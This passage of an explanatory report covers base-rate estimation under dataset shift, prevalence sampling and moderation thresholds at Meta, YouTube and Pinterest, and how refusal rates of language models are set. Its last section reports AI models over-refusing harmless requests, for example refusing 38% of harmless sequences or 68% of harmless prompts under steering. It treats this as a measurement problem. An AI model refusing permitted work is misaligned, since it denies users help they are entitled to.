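In the second round the guess is 1.40%. Moving the base rate from 1% to 1.40% multiplies all the odds by about 1.4, so the three scores become 0.85, 0.26 and 0.014. The scores for all cases now add up to about 166, so the next guess is 1.66%. The third round gives 1.82%, and by the eighth the guess is 1.99%. It settles at 2%, where the average corrected score equals the base rate used to correct the scores.

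On the same posts, counting scores above 0.5 would give an estimate of 0.9%. Averaging the uncorrected scores, which is only the first round of the algorithm, would give 1.4%.

Each round makes the observed scores more probable under the assumption of label shift, so the final guess is a maximum-likelihood estimate. Saerens and colleagues warned that the algorithm might stop at a local peak, where small changes make the fit worse but a very different guess would fit better. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, which rules out such peaks.

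In the experiment on artificial data from the previous section, EM needed at most five rounds. When the true base rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix method estimated 18.1%. When the true rate was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Label shift held by construction, but both methods erred toward 50%, the base rate in the training data, because the network's scores only approximated the right probabilities. These errors had little effect on decisions. When the true rate was 10%, correcting the scores with the EM estimate gave an accuracy of 93.6%, 0.4 percentage points below the accuracy with the true rate.

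Saerens and colleagues also proposed a test of whether the base rate has changed. It compares the likelihood of the new data at the old rate with their likelihood at the estimated rate. In their experiment, the test detected a change in every run where the rate had changed and in none of the ten where it hadn't. Because the test assumes label shift, however, it can also give a significant result when something else has changed.

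### Calibration and comparisons between methods

EM treats scores as probabilities, so it works badly when they aren't. Adjusted counting doesn't have this weakness because it measures the classifier's error rates directly. Alexandari and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing the class shares drastically. With uncalibrated scores and 8,000 test images, the median squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old shares was 0.0080 for EM and 0.0009 for a version of black-box shift estimation that uses average scores. After a calibration that included an offset for each class, EM's error fell to 0.0002, while the other method's barely changed. The popular calibration method without offsets left EM's error at 0.0069. On a similar set with 100 classes, correcting the scores with EM raised accuracy by 14 percentage points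 without calibration and by 24 with it.

Alexandari and colleagues recommend setting the algorithm's "old base rate" to the average of the classifier's own scores on old data, instead of the share of old cases that people labelled as violations. Suppose the scores average 3% on old data in which only 1% of posts broke the rules. If the operator enters 1% as the old rate and runs the algorithm on more data of the same kind, the first average will be 3%, and the estimate will move away from 1% although nothing has changed. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the estimate stays the same in this situation only if the old rate is the classifier's average score on old data.

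Later comparisons mostly favour methods that use the whole distribution of scores. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2019) found in simulations that plain adjusted counting gave the widest confidence intervals of the methods tested and maximum likelihood gave some of the narrowest. Better classifiers narrowed the intervals. Igiraneza and colleagues compared eleven methods with their own, which sorts scores into bins and learns how each class spreads across them. With a reasonably good classifier, their method had the narrowest intervals that still contained the true rate as often as they should. EM with calibrated scores came second, and its estimates were about as accurate, or slightly more accurate on several real datasets.

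*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) is the largest of the recent comparisons and ranks six methods on 42 datasets of text, images and tables. The paper's own method, which fits a smooth curve to the scores of each class, had the best average rank for absolute error, 1.9. An older method of the same type had 2.2, EM had 2.5, adjusted counting 4.1 and plain counting 4.6. Averaging the scores without correction came last at 5.7.

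The uncertainty estimates were less impressive. Moreo and colleagues measured how often a method's intervals contained the true shares of all the classes at once. The target was 95%. The actual rate was off by 60 percentage points on average for plain counting, and by 13 for the best methods after tuning.

These rankings apply only to label shift. Moreo and colleagues simulated most of the shifts by drawing labelled examples in chosen class proportions, which leaves the mix of cases within each class unchanged. Moreo notes in the 2025 paper that averaging calibrated scores, the method that came last, is accurate under covariate shift. Wu and Resnick object that this way of building test sets is unrealistic for social media research, where nobody has labels for every post and the data may change in other ways. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes estimation under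 covariate or concept shift as generally harder and often dependent on extra assumptions or knowledge of the subject.

### What has to stay the same

Wu and Resnick organise these methods by what each one assumes to be stable. Their framework, "Calibrate-Extrapolate", has two phases. In the calibration phase, a researcher labels a sample from a base dataset and works out what share of the items at each score belong to the class. This relation is the *calibration curve*. The curve and the number of items at each score together fully describe how scores and true labels are related in the base dataset.

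In the extrapolation phase, the researcher has only scores for a new dataset and has to assume that something about the old one still holds. One option is to assume that the calibration curve is unchanged, so an item with a score of 0.8 is as likely to belong to the class as before. The estimate is then the average of the calibrated scores. The other option is to assume that the distribution of scores within each class is unchanged, so violating posts get high and low scores in the same proportions as before, and so do harmless ones. The estimate is then the share of violating posts in the mixture of the two classes that best matches the new scores. Adjusted counting and EM also rely on this second assumption, which follows from label shift.

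The choice of method matters a great deal even in the small running example. The table shows the estimates from four methods after each of the three changes from the previous section: twice as many violations, twice as many posts in each suspicious group, or a new rule that permits the violations in the top group.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True base rate | 2% | 2% | 0.6% |
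| Counting scores above 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Adjusted counting | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Averaging the scores | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| EM | 2.0% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

EM does worst under covariate shift because it uses the most information from the old data. The share of posts that score zero has dropped from about 78% to 55%. No violation in the old data scored zero, so under the label-shift assumption only a large increase in violations could explain the drop. This change would also be highly significant in the likelihood test, even though the estimate is almost three times too high.

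Under concept shift, the scores are the same as before the rule changed, so three of the methods return the old base rate of 1%. Plain counting comes closest to the true base rate, but only by luck. No method that uses only the scores can detect the new rule.

Wu and Resnick ran a larger simulation with 20,000 items in each dataset, and with a strong and a weak classifier.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True rate | Estimate assuming a stable spread within classes | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
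| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread within classes | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Spread within classes | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates under the right assumption, but under the wrong one its estimates were useless and the strong classifier's were off by a few points. Wrongly assuming a stable calibration curve understates changes in the base rate, because if the curve runs from 20% to 60%, the estimate can't leave that range. Wrongly assuming a stable spread within classes overstates changes and can push the estimate to 0% or 100%.

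The same gap appeared in their estimates of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They calibrated Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, on about 1,150 labelled comments per platform from August 2021, then estimated weekly rates for 2022. Late in the year, Twitter looked less toxic than Reddit under one assumption and more toxic under the other. The confidence intervals covered only sampling error, which was much smaller than the gap between the estimates under the two assumptions.

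Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between label shift and covariate shift by asking what causes what. A disease causes symptoms, so when it spreads, the patients who have it should show much the same symptoms as patients did before, which is label shift. On social media, readers judge whether a post is toxic from its words, which fits covariate shift better. Even under covariate shift, the calibration curve can change. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.2 both to rough jokes, of which 10% break the rules, and to veiled threats, of which 30% do. If threats become more common, the share of violations at that score rises, although the right label for any given post stays the same.

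They also propose comparing estimates from two different classifiers. If the estimates are similar under one assumption and different under the other, the first assumption is more plausible. Their own data allowed an unplanned comparison of this kind, because Perspective API changed in May 2022 and began to give many comments much lower scores. The estimates based on a stable spread within classes fell sharply at once, while those based on a stable calibration curve changed little. Toxicity itself is unlikely to have dropped on all three platforms that same week, so Wu and Resnick favour the calibration-curve assumption for this task. A more direct check is to label a sample of the new data and see what has stayed the same.

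### Sampling and labelling

Wu and Resnick see limited use for a classifier on a single dataset at one point in time, because a researcher can label a random sample and calculate the share of violations in it. Large platforms do this regularly.

Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains how the company measures violations on Facebook and Instagram. Staff draw a sample of content views, label the content in each as violating or not, and estimate the percentage of all views that went to violating content. Meta publishes the estimate as a 95% confidence interval, such as 18 to 20 views in every 10,000. The measurement covers parts of the services that account for more than 90% of views and leaves out private messages.

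Rare violations are the main difficulty. If 0.1% of views are violating, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. If the sample contains none, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, because at that rate one sample in twenty would contain none. For its rarest categories, Meta therefore publishes only an upper limit, and cautions that changes of a few hundredths of a percentage point may not be meaningful.

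One remedy is to sample more heavily where violations are likely. For example, if violations are more common in Facebook groups than in the main feed, Meta samples more views from groups. Dobi and colleagues built a system at Pinterest that takes this further, using the scores of the company's moderation models to choose what to label.

Suppose a model marks 1,000 of 10,000 posts as risky. The risky group contains 82 violations and the other 9,000 posts contain 18, so the true base rate is 1%. An analyst labels 500 posts from each group and finds, on average, 41 violations among the risky posts and one among the others. The raw share of violations in the sample is 42 out of 1,000, or 4.2%. This is more than four times the true rate because risky posts make up half the sample but only a tenth of all posts.

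The analyst knows each post's chance of selection and can use it to remove the bias. Each risky post had a 1 in 2 chance of entering the sample, so each one sampled stands for 2 posts. Each of the others had a 1 in 18 chance, so each one sampled stands for 18. The estimate is 41 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 100 violations, or 1%. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. A random sample of 1,000 posts would also give 1% on average, but with a standard error of about 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for the weighted sample.

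Suppose users invent a new kind of violation that the model fails to recognise, leaving only 10 of the 100 violations in the risky group and 90 outside it. The analyst finds about five in each half of the sample, so the estimate is still correct, at 5 × 2 + 5 × 18 = 100. But the standard error rises to about 0.39 points, worse than for a random sample. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the scores determine only which posts get labelled. Dobi and colleagues likewise expect changes in their models' scores to widen the confidence intervals.

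In their system, every item has its own chance of selection, roughly proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score. The estimated rate is

rate = sum of (views × label / selection probability) / sum of (views / selection probability)

where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over the sampled items. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. Without it, violations with a score of zero could never enter the sample, and no weight could make up for them. New items that have no score yet get a typical one, so that they can enter too.

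Pinterest has run the system every day for more than a year. In the three policy areas the paper reports, the share of violations was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high in samples drawn by views and risk score as in samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual rate. The rates are confidential. They correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports measuring them separately.

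A language model does most of the labelling. It reads a description of the policy that specialists wrote or reviewed, along with the item's text and images, and returns a label with a short reason. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time. Measured against specialists' labels, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy.

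Sampling still works after changes that break the methods based on classifier outputs, because it uses nothing from the old data. Its weights come from selection probabilities that the operator set, so they are known whatever users post. In the running example, a labelled sample would give the correct rate of 2% on average under the covariate shift. It would also give the correct rate of 0.6% under the concept shift if the labellers applied the new rule. Pinterest tracks versions of its policies and prompts, and occasionally relabels old samples so that earlier rates remain comparable.

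### What labelling errors still do

The labeller's mistakes still bias the result, as they would bias any classifier's count. Dobi and colleagues give a correction for this, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where *r* is the share of violations that the labeller catches and *f* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks as violating. This is adjusted counting again, with the labeller in place of the moderation classifier, and it has the same weakness for rare classes. Suppose the measured rate is 0.3% and the labeller catches 90% of violations. If *f* is 0.1%, the true rate is 0.22%. If *f* is 0.2%, the true rate is only 0.11%. Telling these two cases apart with confidence would take specialist labels for about 15,000 harmless items, and those items would have to be recent, because *f* can change when the content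 does.

Choosing items by risk score doesn't reduce this error. In the example with 10,000 posts, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.2% of harmless posts produces only about two false violations in the sample of 1,000. But one is likely to come from the low-risk group and count as 18 posts. On average, the false violations add about 20 to the estimate of 100, as they would in a random sample.

More labels don't help either. Dobi and colleagues attribute day-to-day movement in many policy areas more to how the labeller interprets the policy and to changes in the mix of topics than to sampling error. The company generally leaves the published rate uncorrected and instead monitors *r* and *f* by sending some items to human reviewers each day and retesting the labeller on new sets of specialist labels.

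That is reasonable for following a trend, since a constant *f* adds nearly the same amount every day, but a classifier's target rate has to be right in absolute terms. If an operator set the target to the measured 0.3% when the true rate was 0.22%, the classifier's scores would add up to about a third more violations than actually occurred.

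## Thresholds, review quotas and surges in content moderation

A moderation team that knows violations have become more common must still choose whether to hold its threshold, the number of posts it flags, or its precision constant. These three choices have very different results during a surge.

### Three policies in one surge

Suppose violations rise from 1% to 5% of a platform's 10,000 daily posts but look the same as before. Before the surge, the classifier flags every post that scores at least 0.8. It flags 50 posts, 45 of them violations, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. Under label shift, this threshold still flags 45% of violations and 0.05% of harmless posts. A lower threshold would flag 72% of violations and 0.42% of harmless posts.

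| | Flags | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the surge | 50 | 45 | 55 | 5 | 90% |
| Fixed threshold | 230 | 225 | 275 | 5 | 98% |
| Fixed number of flags | 50 | 50 | 450 | 0 | 100% |
| Fixed precision | 400 | 360 | 140 | 40 | 90% |

With a fixed threshold, the team wrongly flags no more posts than before, and precision rises because violations now make up a larger share of posts. But the team misses 275 violations a day instead of 55, and anyone who reviews the flags has more than four times as much work.

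A fixed number of flags keeps the workload manageable for a team with time to check only 50 posts a day. But to flag only 50, the team has to raise the threshold, so it sees only the most blatant posts and misses nine out of ten violations. Its reviewers also contribute little, since practically every post they check breaks the rules. The team would do better to remove the 230 posts above the old threshold automatically and have reviewers check the 50 posts just below it. At least 40 of those 50 would be violations, so the team would catch at least 265 violations and remove only 5 harmless posts by mistake.

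Keeping precision fixed catches the most violations but flags eight times as many harmless posts as before. The additional flags are also less accurate than the average. Lowering the threshold flags another 135 violations and 35 harmless posts, so only 79% of the additional flags are correct.

All of these policies change the standard of proof after the surge. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss. When violations go from 1% to 5%, every post's odds of breaking the rules rise by a factor of 5.2. A post with an old score of 0.8 now has a 95% probability of breaking them, and a post with an old score of 0.43 has an 80% probability. If a wrong flag is still four times as bad as a miss, the team should lower its threshold on the old scores to 0.43. It would then flag more than 230 posts but fewer than 400, because some of the posts that fixed precision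 adds have a probability below 80%.

### YouTube in 2020 and the evidence from appeals

YouTube faced a similar choice in spring 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced the number of videos its staff could review. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could have removed only what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations up. It chose instead to let its software remove many videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be harmless.

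YouTube's removals more than doubled from the previous quarter, to 11.4 million videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. Removals for violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, more than tripled. The company had good reason to expect mistakes, because every quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged.

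Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the removals. YouTube reinstated 50% of the videos they appealed, up from 25% the quarter before. Appeals also doubled, so reinstatements roughly quadrupled while removals somewhat more than doubled. This suggests a larger share of removals was wrong.

The size of the error rate is much harder to infer. Reinstatements came to less than 1.5% of removals, or at most about 170,000 videos. If the appealed removals were typical, half of all removals, or 5.7 million videos, were wrong. The true number is probably between these figures, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but many of them never do. According to Axios, 42% of the removed videos had no views, and their uploaders may not have cared enough to appeal.

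Even the trend is uncertain, because YouTube changed the conditions for appeals at the same time. It assigned more staff to them and stopped issuing strikes (penalties that count against an account) for most videos removed without human review, which gave uploaders less reason to appeal. Appeals also don't measure missed violations, because uploaders have no reason to appeal when a violating video stays up.

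### Meta's thresholds in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel from Gaza, and Israel began a military campaign in response. Violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reports that Meta then lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers for hate speech, incitement and bullying automatically removed content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The Board is an external body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

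Meta lowered the thresholds for safety reasons. The change made it less likely to miss violations while it had too few human reviewers, but more likely to remove harmless posts about the war. The company called the change temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

The published figures concern a related measure, the hiding of comments on Instagram. Meta normally hid a comment when its system was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner and colleagues, 2023) that Meta cut this threshold in part of the Middle East and then again for the Palestinian territories alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren relayed the newspaper's figures, a cut to 40% and later to 25%, in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 14 December 2023. Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta's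 platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, lists Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories as the places covered by the first cut.

If the surge were pure label shift and the harm from each kind of error stayed the same, the odds of violation would have to rise sixfold to justify cutting the threshold from 80% (odds of 4) to 40% (odds of 2/3). Cutting it from 80% to 25% (odds of 1/3) would require a twelvefold rise.

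| Threshold | Odds at the threshold | Required rise in the odds of violation | New base rate if the old one was 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | none | 1% |
| 40% | 2/3 | 6 times | 5.7% |
| 25% | 1/3 | 12 times | 10.8% |

This is only an illustration, because Meta published no such calculation. The same thresholds could be justified without any change in the base rate if Meta had come to consider missed violations worse relative to wrongly hidden comments. A threshold of 80% treats a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed violation, and a threshold of 25% treats a miss as three times as bad as a wrongly hidden comment. If the scores were still correct, three out of four comments with a score of exactly 25% would be harmless, and Meta would be hiding them to avoid missing the fourth. Its appeal to safety fits this explanation at least as well as a change in the base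 rate. Both changes could also have contributed. The cut to 40% would be justified if the odds of a violation had doubled and Meta considered a miss three times as bad as before, relative to a wrongly hidden comment.

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments before the first cut. This doesn't establish a sixfold rise in odds, even though the figures are similar, because it is an increase in the number of comments, not in the base rate. If harmless comments grew as fast as hateful ones, the base rate didn't change.

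Ynetnews also reports that a spokesperson explained the second cut by saying that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, and that Meta lowered the threshold to bring the results into line with other regions. This argument relies on base rates, but it does not necessarily lead to an equal standard for each comment. If the odds of violation were twice as high in the Palestinian territories as elsewhere in the region, and label shift accounted for the difference, a threshold of 25% there would require the same real probability of violation as 40% elsewhere. If Meta wanted to leave equally few hateful comments visible everywhere, it would usually have to go further and hide Palestinian comments at a lower real probability than comments elsewhere.

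This reasoning holds only if a score means the same thing in every language. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. According to Shtaya, Meta admitted internally that it was not using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments, for lack of data. A common threshold of 40% can't have the same effect on hostile comments in two languages if the classifier for one of them is switched off. If the system gave harmless comments in Palestinian Arabic inflated scores, a threshold of 25% would hide many of them regardless of the base rate.

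### The same footage with a different purpose

The hostage case shows how quickly the label shift assumption can fail in a war. It concerned a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta at first removed all such footage from the attack, to protect the hostages' dignity and because people were using it to celebrate or promote Hamas. Meta then noticed that the reasons for sharing the videos had changed. Hostages' families were posting them to raise awareness, and the Israeli government and news organisations were using them to counter claims that the attack had not happened.

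Meta then also changed its rule, which had originally banned the footage even in posts that condemned the attack. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow such posts behind a warning screen, but only from accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November and announced it on 5 December. This rule change was a concept shift, and a correction for label shift handles neither it nor the earlier change in what people meant by the same images.

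Meta removed the video because its software matched it to a bank of banned footage, not because of the lowered thresholds, and the Board found that the removal followed the rule in force at the time. But a classifier that responds mainly to images has the same problem when people start posting similar images for a different purpose. Suppose that, in the earlier example, violations stay at 100 a day, but people also post 400 videos to condemn what they show, and the classifier can't distinguish these from violations.

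| | Flags | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old threshold | 230 | 45 | 185 | 20% |
| 50 flags | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Lower threshold | 400 | 72 | 328 | 18% |

The scores, and therefore the numbers of flags, are the same as in the surge of real violations, so an operator who sees only the scores can't tell the two situations apart. But lowering the threshold, which added 135 correct flags and 35 wrong ones in the real surge, adds 27 correct flags and 143 wrong ones here. The quota does the least harm to innocent users because it can never produce more than 50 wrong flags. A team that measured its precision on freshly labelled posts would discover the problem, since no threshold could bring precision anywhere near 90%.

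The companion decision, the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, involves a mistake of this kind. In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, with a caption condemning the attack. Meta had also lowered its threshold for graphic content, and its automated systems removed the post. The user appealed, but Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal because its classifiers had given the video a high confidence score for breaking the rules. With a score that high, Meta's systems might have removed the post under the old threshold too.

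Meta restored the video only after the Board selected the case. Meta then concluded that it should not have removed the post, and that even a more graphic version should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. In statistics like YouTube's, this case would have counted as a failed appeal even though the removal was wrong.

The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, and it considered Meta's initial ban on hostage footage reasonable. But it found that Meta should have relaxed the ban for all users before 16 November. In the hospital case, it said safety concerns did not justify erring on the side of removing graphic posts that condemn or raise awareness of possible war crimes. Meta had not given users strikes for removals based on its bank of banned videos. The Board thought such measures helpful but insufficient, because users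 still could not share important information.

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) provides more evidence of wrongful removals. The organisation publicly asked for examples of censorship on any side of the conflict, in English, Arabic and Hebrew. It examined 1,285 reports and judged that 1,050 involved suppressing legitimate content. All but one of these concerned peaceful support for Palestinians. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeal system malfunctioned, so any error rate based on appeals would omit these cases.

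The sample came mostly from people who chose to respond, and Human Rights Watch cautions that it does not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. It therefore can't show what share of removals was wrong, or that Meta wrongly removed pro-Palestinian posts a thousand times as often as pro-Israeli ones. It is also weak evidence about the lowered thresholds, because most of the content was in English and it came from more than 60 countries, while Meta lowered the thresholds for a few places in the Middle East. Meta acknowledged to Human Rights Watch that its temporary measures could end up "inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content".

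In reply to Warren, Meta disclosed that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after 7 October. Meta had the data to separate this figure by language, but The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024) reported that it declined to do so. Even that breakdown would not have settled whether its enforcement was fair, since a count of takedowns doesn't show how many were correct.

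### Meta's retreat from automated enforcement

In January 2025, Meta announced that its filters would now focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would rely more on user reports for milder ones. It would also require more confidence before removing a post. When he announced the changes, Zuckerberg acknowledged that they meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. To reduce these mistakes, it switched off the automated systems that made too many, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of enforcement mistakes in the United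 States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

A company can halve its mistaken removals by removing half as much content with the same precision, so a fall in mistakes doesn't show that its decisions became more accurate. If 10% to 20% of removals are mistaken, eliminating half of those mistakes would alone reduce total removals by only 5% to 10%. Any larger drop would mean that the company also made fewer correct removals, either because it missed more violations or because users posted fewer.

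Later in 2025, Meta began to publish global precision figures. Staff estimate precision by relabelling a sample of the items the company acted on, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The first figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, Meta reported around 91% and 92% respectively.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes a second measure, the total number of items Meta removes by mistake. This number can grow in a surge even if precision stays at 90%, as the fixed-precision policy in the first table shows. Meta makes the same point and names major events as one cause of such spikes. Its rate of mistakes stayed steady in the last quarter of 2025, but Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

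Meta measures precision separately for each type of violation because the types differ so much in size. On Facebook, it acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. A single overall figure could therefore hide low precision in a small category. If 200 million spam removals had a precision of 95% and 8 million removals for violence had a precision of 60%, overall precision would still be about 94%. A global average could also hide errors in one region or language.

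Expressing mistakes as a share of all content makes them look smaller still. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in the third quarter of 2025. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million items.

### Why prevalence and precision don't reveal recall

Throughout this period, Meta reported that the prevalence of most violations was stable. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

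| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | In Q2, changes to reduce mistakes; in Q3, largely changes in reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

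The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, and the explanations include changes in what users posted, how much Meta caught, and how it measured the share. The explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is the clearest sign that reducing mistakes led to more missed violations. More recently, better detection has reduced some violations. Meta credits language models with lowering the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so the latest figures may not be fully comparable with earlier ones.

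Recall can fall even when prevalence is stable and precision is high. It depends on how many violations users post, whereas precision covers only what the platform removes and prevalence only what people still see. Suppose users make a million posts a year. In the first year, 10,000 of them are violations and the platform removes 9,000 of those. In the second year, 2,000 are violations and the platform removes 1,000. Each year 1,000 violations stay up, so if all posts get the same number of views, prevalence is about 0.1% in both years. Precision could also be 90% in both years, but recall drops from 90% to 50%.

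In this example, an outsider could detect the drop by multiplying the number of removals by the precision and comparing the result with the 1,000 violations left up. Meta's figures don't allow this calculation because Meta counts removals in items and prevalence in views. If 0.1% of views go to violations, those violations could be 1,000 posts with an average audience or 10,000 posts with a tenth of that audience. With 9,000 correct removals, recall would be 90% in the first case and 47% in the second.

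Platforms also publish the share of removed content that their software found before any user reported it, and readers can easily mistake this for recall. YouTube's software was the first to detect 95% of the videos the company removed in the spring of 2020, but that figure excludes violations that nobody found.

Outside measurements can show a different trend from a company's own. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's prevalence figures, which include only what its current rules forbid. Comments that became permissible when Meta loosened its rules in 2025 are no longer included, even if outside researchers consider them hateful.

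To measure recall, a platform would have to label a random sample of everything users posted, including what it later removed, and check what share of the violations it had caught. The sample would need to be large. If 1% of posts break the rules, 10,000 labelled posts would contain about 100 violations, which is enough to estimate a recall of 50% to within about ten percentage points.

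## Refusal rates in language models

A chatbot's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines to answer. Like a moderation system's flag rate, it combines correct refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones, so the total is a poor measure of either. Suppose two models each receive a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If one refuses exactly the 1,000 harmful requests, and the other answers those but refuses 1,000 harmless ones, both have a refusal rate of 0.1%.

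*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins, and found that their refusal rates differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. At these rates, Sonnet 5 would refuse 38% of a set with no toxins, and Opus 4.8 would refuse the same share of a set in which 44% of the sequences were toxins. A low refusal rate didn't mean good screening either, since Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage but let every toxin through.

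### How a refusal rate becomes a target

Training data can build a base rate into a model without anyone choosing it. Developers train models on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with answers. If half the prompts are harmful but only one real request in 1,000 is, a classifier trained on that mix will greatly overestimate the chance that a request is harmful. A request it scores at 0.99 has only a 9% chance of being harmful in real use, by the Bayes correction described earlier. A chatbot doesn't usually compute a separate score before it answers, but a large share of harmful prompts in training probably makes it more likely to refuse too.

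The content of the examples matters as well as their proportions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company reduced a biology classifier's false alarms. Staff rewrote the rules behind its training data to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier.

A more direct method is to set a classifier's threshold so that it refuses a chosen share of traffic. Many chatbots run alongside a separate classifier that can block a request or stop a response. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a classifier tuned this way would refuse the 100 with the highest scores.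 On Anthropic's own traffic, two systems with the same target refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries, so a threshold set on one population only roughly determines the refusal rate on another.

Researchers also choose between versions of a model by setting a limit on how often it may refuse harmless prompts. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, edited a small part of the weights of six open models to make them refuse requests in five categories, such as crime and legal advice. For each model and category, they tried edits of different strengths and looked for the one that refused the largest share of harmful prompts while refusing fewer than 10% of harmless ones. They raised the limit to 15% for health and legal advice, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart.

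In the final results, four of the 30 edited models exceeded their ceiling, the worst at 15.8%. Some overshoot is expected, because picking the strongest setting that stays under a limit favours settings whose measured rate was low by chance.

The ceiling is still useful. On crime-related prompts, one of the models refused about 90% of the harmful ones both with this method and with activation steering, a standard alternative that changes the model's internal activity while it runs. But it refused only 2.8% of the harmless ones with this method, compared with 68% with activation steering. The two methods would have looked equally good if only harmful prompts had been tested.

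Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They chose the weakest steering that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless prompts under a set limit. They tried eleven ways of steering, each derived from a different set of prompts, such as hate speech or questions with missing information. All eleven raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. Like lowering the threshold for refusal, this kind of steering makes a model refuse more without making it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

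### One harmful request in a thousand

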